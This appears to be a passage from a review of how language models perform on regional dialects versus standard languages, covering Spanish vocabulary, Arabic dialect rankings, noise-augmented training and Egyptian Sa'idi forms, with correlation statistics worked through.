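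Kawasaki (2026) found in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* that even the best predictor of performance can change with the form of the question. Ten models had to say which words people in a given country normally use for something. For a car, the usual word in Spain is *coche*, while Argentines use *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. When the models chose from a list, a country's lexical distance from Spain generally predicted performance better than the amount of online text from the country. The reverse was generally true when they answered yes or no about one word at a time. Equatorial Guinea, which has little online text but shares much of its vocabulary with Spain, came third on average with lists and last with yes/no questions.

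The link with distance from Spain is partly a result of the study's design. Kawasaki chose Spain as the reference because models scored best on it, then included it as one of the 21 countries, at a distance of zero.

Chile has the fourth-largest amount of online text but the lowest list score for every model. Kawasaki attributes this to its distinctive vocabulary, but errors in the database could also explain it. Strong and weak models all scored between 0.125 and 0.152 on Chile, close to the 0.137 that a simple baseline reached across all countries. On yes/no questions, GPT-4o scored 0.41 for Chile and at least 0.61 for every other country. Chileans could check a sample of the entries to find out which explanation is right.

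The distance between a dialect and the standard language is hard to measure. *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026) counts how many letters have to change to turn a standard sentence into a dialect one. By this count, the Western dialect was closer to the standard than the Central one, although linguists would expect the reverse. One reason may be that the Central sentences changed the word order more, and moving a word counts as changing many letters even if the word itself stays the same.

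Lee and colleagues report that models also lose more accuracy in English dialects that differ more from Standard American English. But they generated the dialect questions with software, so part of the extra loss may come from questions the software garbled.

### Whether the ranking of models stays the same

A developer choosing between models may not need to know the exact dialect scores if the best model in the standard variety is also the best in dialect. Altakrori and colleagues published results for 19 models on the same questions in MSA and five dialects. They chose not to rank the models because they knew too little about how each was trained to explain the differences, but their scores can be used to calculate how similar the rankings are across these varieties.

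*Spearman's rank correlation* compares two rankings. Each of the n models gets a rank in MSA and a rank in the dialect, and d is the difference between the two. The correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is calculated from the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. NileChat-3B ranks ninth in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and fifth in Moroccan Arabic, which adds 4² = 16 to the sum. Falcon-H1-7B falls from third to sixth and adds 9. The other 17 models add 11, so the sum is 36. With n = 19 models, ρ = 1 − (6 × 36)/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 216/6,840 = 0.97.

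The last column of the table shows how many of the 171 possible pairs of models change order.

| Compared with MSA | Sum of d² | ρ | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 4 | 0.996 | 2 |
| Emirati | 7.5 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Saudi | 8 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Egyptian | 20 | 0.98 | 6 |
| Moroccan | 36 | 0.97 | 8 |
| English | 294 | 0.74 | 36 |

MSA rankings predict how these models rank in dialect well, and much better than English rankings do. Nile-Chat-12B came first in MSA and all five dialects. Falcon-H1-7B came first in English, but on the 3,135 Moroccan questions it scored 3.2 points lower than Nile-Chat-12B, which means it answered about 100 fewer correctly.

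Subtracting a fixed amount from the MSA score also predicts the average dialect score well. The mean gap is 4.2 points, and the gaps for 18 of the 19 models are within 1.3 points of that. This works less well for a single dialect such as Moroccan, where the gap ranges from 1.8 to 9.8 points.

The high correlations partly reflect the wide range of ability among the models. Their MSA scores run from 31 to 64 percent, and a model that lacks the knowledge being tested will score badly in any variety. Among the nine best models in MSA, which differ by only 8 points, the correlation between MSA and Moroccan scores is 0.75. Buyers are more likely to be choosing between models this close. SILMA-9B leads NileChat-3B by 2.0 points in MSA but trails it by 4.1 in Moroccan, as one might expect if NileChat-3B was trained on more Moroccan text.

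Rewording alone can also change the order of models. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) replaced words in MMLU questions without changing their meaning and compared the model rankings before and after. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.98. Between the MSA and Moroccan rankings, tau works out to 0.91, so the order changes somewhat more, though the two studies tested different models.

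Similar rankings justify using Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) scores to rule out weak models, but they don't measure the gap between standard and dialect scores. The evidence also comes from small open models answering translated exam questions. The best system for spoken commands in German was not the best in Bavarian, and the best model on local expressions for mainland China was not clearly the best for Hong Kong. The leading commercial models also tend to score close together, so small changes can put a different one first. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models on exam questions in 91 languages and found that model rankings largely held across languages, but first place was less stable.

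### Whether training on one variety helps another

Standard text is plentiful, so it would be convenient if more of it also improved a model's handling of dialect. Srivastava and Chiang tested this in August 2026 by continuing to train Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on web text in German, Italian and Arabic, most of it in the standard variety. One version of the model read the text unaltered. The others read text altered in one of four ways:

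- random letters added, removed, replaced or swapped
- words split into different tokens, with the spelling unchanged
- some tokens replaced with random ones
- spellings changed according to typical sound differences between the standard and its dialects

They then trained simple classifiers to do each task from the model's internal activity, using only examples in the standard language. The table gives average scores on dialect examples, out of 100.

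| Task | No further training | Unaltered text | Random letters | Best other alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: type of command | 61.1 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 67.4 (sounds) |
| German: details of command | 14.7 | 16.1 | 18.7 | 17.0 (random tokens) |
| German: names | 42.7 | 42.7 | 45.7 | 45.1 (sounds) |
| Italian: type of command | 70.4 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 75.5 (sounds) |
| Italian: details of command | 18.1 | 20.2 | 18.9 | 21.1 (random tokens) |
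| Italian: names | 51.6 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 54.8 (random tokens) |
| Arabic: topic | 73.9 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 76.5 (random tokens) |
| Arabic: positive or negative | 54.5 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.4 (splitting) |
| Arabic: names | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.7 | 53.5 (random tokens) |

Text altered with random letters gave the best result in six of the nine tasks, but the random letters clearly helped only in German. Unaltered text raised German dialect scores by an average of 1.9 points, and random letters added another 3.8. In Italian, the gains were 2.9 and 0.7 points. In Arabic, unaltered text raised scores by 3.7 points and random letters added nothing. Repeated training runs typically varied by about a point, so the Italian gain from random letters may be due to chance.

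Part of the explanation is how the model splits words into tokens. German and Italian dialect spellings break into more tokens than standard ones. Random letter changes have a similar effect, so training on them exposes the model to unfamiliar pieces. Llama-2 already splits Arabic almost letter by letter, in both MSA and dialect, so letter changes add little that is new. A model with a tokenizer better suited to Arabic might respond differently. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because Italian dialect had the largest increase in tokens per word but German benefited more.

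Srivastava and Chiang also measured how similar the model's internal activity was for a standard sentence and its dialect version. When the model was trained on text with randomly altered letters, scores improved most where this similarity had increased most (a correlation of 0.81). After training on unaltered text, improvement was instead linked to better prediction of the text, but only weakly (0.38). Training on altered text may therefore help the model treat different spellings alike, while training on unaltered text may improve its general knowledge of the language. These are correlations across a small number of varieties, so they don't prove either mechanism.

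A test in Standard German would not have shown the benefit of altering letters in the training text. Extra training on unaltered text and on text with random letters both gave 95.5 percent on Standard German commands, but the version trained with random letters scored almost 6 points higher on dialect commands. It still scored 24 points lower in dialect than in Standard German, compared with 33 points lower before the extra training.

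Training on real dialect data also has uneven effects. Kantharuban and colleagues trained two translation systems on increasing amounts of dialect data. With Low German data, one system got better at translating into English but remained poor at translating into Low German. They also trained speech recognizers on people reading prepared sentences in Bengali, Georgian and Tamil, languages whose written standard differs greatly from everyday speech. The recognizers improved on prepared speech but hardly improved on conversation, where Whisper sometimes got worse.

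Developers could instead translate the question without changing the model. Altakrori and colleagues used Google Translate to turn the dialect questions into English, which raised average accuracy by 5.6 points. Two models with weak Arabic accounted for much of this gain, and the other 17 gained about 3.6 points on average. Translating the questions into English and then into MSA raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points. Accuracy therefore stayed below the MSA score even after this translation, probably because two rounds of translation introduced errors.

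### Whether one dialect can stand for its neighbours

The German scores for identifying the type of command are averages over three dialects, which responded differently to the same training. More training on unaltered Standard German text raised accuracy on Bavarian commands from 62.8 to 71.7 percent, but accuracy on Swiss German fell from 53.0 to 51.9 percent. Training on text altered with random letters improved both, to 77.8 percent for Bavarian and 60.0 percent for Swiss German. A developer who tested only Bavarian could wrongly conclude that more training on unaltered text also helps Swiss German speakers.

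Models can also lose different amounts of accuracy on dialects that share a country or a border. Pan and colleagues tested models on MMLU questions in standard English and in dialect. Of the questions GPT-4o mini answered correctly in standard English, it got 5.1 percent wrong in Appalachian English and 7.3 percent wrong in Southern English. For Gemma 2B, the figures were 11.1 and 16.2 percent. These figures don't count questions the models got wrong in standard English but right in dialect, and the rules for converting questions into dialect may change more questions in one dialect than in the other.

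In the Arabic results, scores for some pairs of dialects track each other more closely than scores for other pairs. The 19 models' Emirati scores ranged from 0.1 points below their Saudi scores to 3.2 points above them. The difference between Egyptian and Moroccan varied more, from 0.1 points in favor of Moroccan to 7.2 in favor of Egyptian. Moroccan has no more word overlap with any of the other four dialects than with MSA, so a test in another dialect may be no better a substitute for a Moroccan test than the MSA one.

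A label such as "Egyptian Arabic" also covers several varieties. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) point out that language technology usually uses the label to mean the educated speech of Cairo. They compared that speech with Sa'idi, the second most widely spoken variety in Egypt, which many Egyptians look down on as rural and uneducated.

In the first test, five models received 134 sets of sentences. Each set had a Cairene version, a Sa'idi version and a version with a made-up form, and these differed mainly in one feature, such as the prefix that marks the future tense. Four of the models assigned the highest probability to the Cairene version about 80 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so about half the time. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the made-up one in about 90 percent of cases. The models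 therefore appear to have learned Sa'idi forms but to assign them lower probability than Cairene forms.

Eida and colleagues then put Cairene and Sa'idi features into multiple-choice questions from three Arabic benchmarks and tested three models. With one feature changed at a time, the Sa'idi score was lower in eight of nine comparisons, by at most 1.7 points, and 0.1 points higher in the ninth.

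Small differences like these can hide many changed answers. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly in only one variety, calculated from the published percentages for 13,400 pairs of questions in AraDiCE's Egyptian test.

| Model | Right only in Cairene | Right only in Sa'idi | Difference in points | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2 8B | 569 | 382 | 1.4 | 36.8 |
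| Llama 3.1 8B | 414 | 326 | 0.7 | 10.5 |
| NileChat-4B | 1,870 | 1,805 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

NileChat-4B seems to change its answers easily after almost any edit, so its errors in Sa'idi alone do not establish a severe bias. Of the questions it answered correctly in Cairene, it got 32 percent wrong in Sa'idi. But of those it answered correctly in Sa'idi, it got 31 percent wrong in Cairene, and the difference between the two counts could be chance. In a test based on MSA questions, it also got 27.5 percent of the questions wrong in MSA after answering them correctly in a Cairene form.

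For Jais-2, the loss in Sa'idi is small but too large to be chance if the pairs are independent. They probably aren't, because the Egyptian part of DialectalArabicMMLU has 3,135 questions but produced 6,739 pairs, so some questions must appear more than once with different features changed. This weakens the statistical evidence. The made-up forms lowered Jais-2's accuracy by 4.1 points on the AraDiCE questions, about three times as much as the Sa'idi forms did. For Llama, the two losses were nearly the same, at 0.8 and 0.7 points, so its loss may come from unfamiliar forms in general.

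For these models, a Cairene score closely predicts the score on the same questions with one Sa'idi feature. It may predict scores less well on questions written by a Sa'idi speaker, because the researchers left the rest of each question in MSA or the original Egyptian and ignored differences in vocabulary and spelling. When they changed two or more features, the losses grew to between 0.8 and 3.9 points, although some of the published counts for that test don't match its percentages. The features come largely from dialect surveys published between the 1960s and 1980s, which the researchers checked against recent recordings. Having Sa'idi speakers translate the questions from scratch, as speakers of the five dialects did for DialectalArabicMMLU, would show how much the single-feature test misses.
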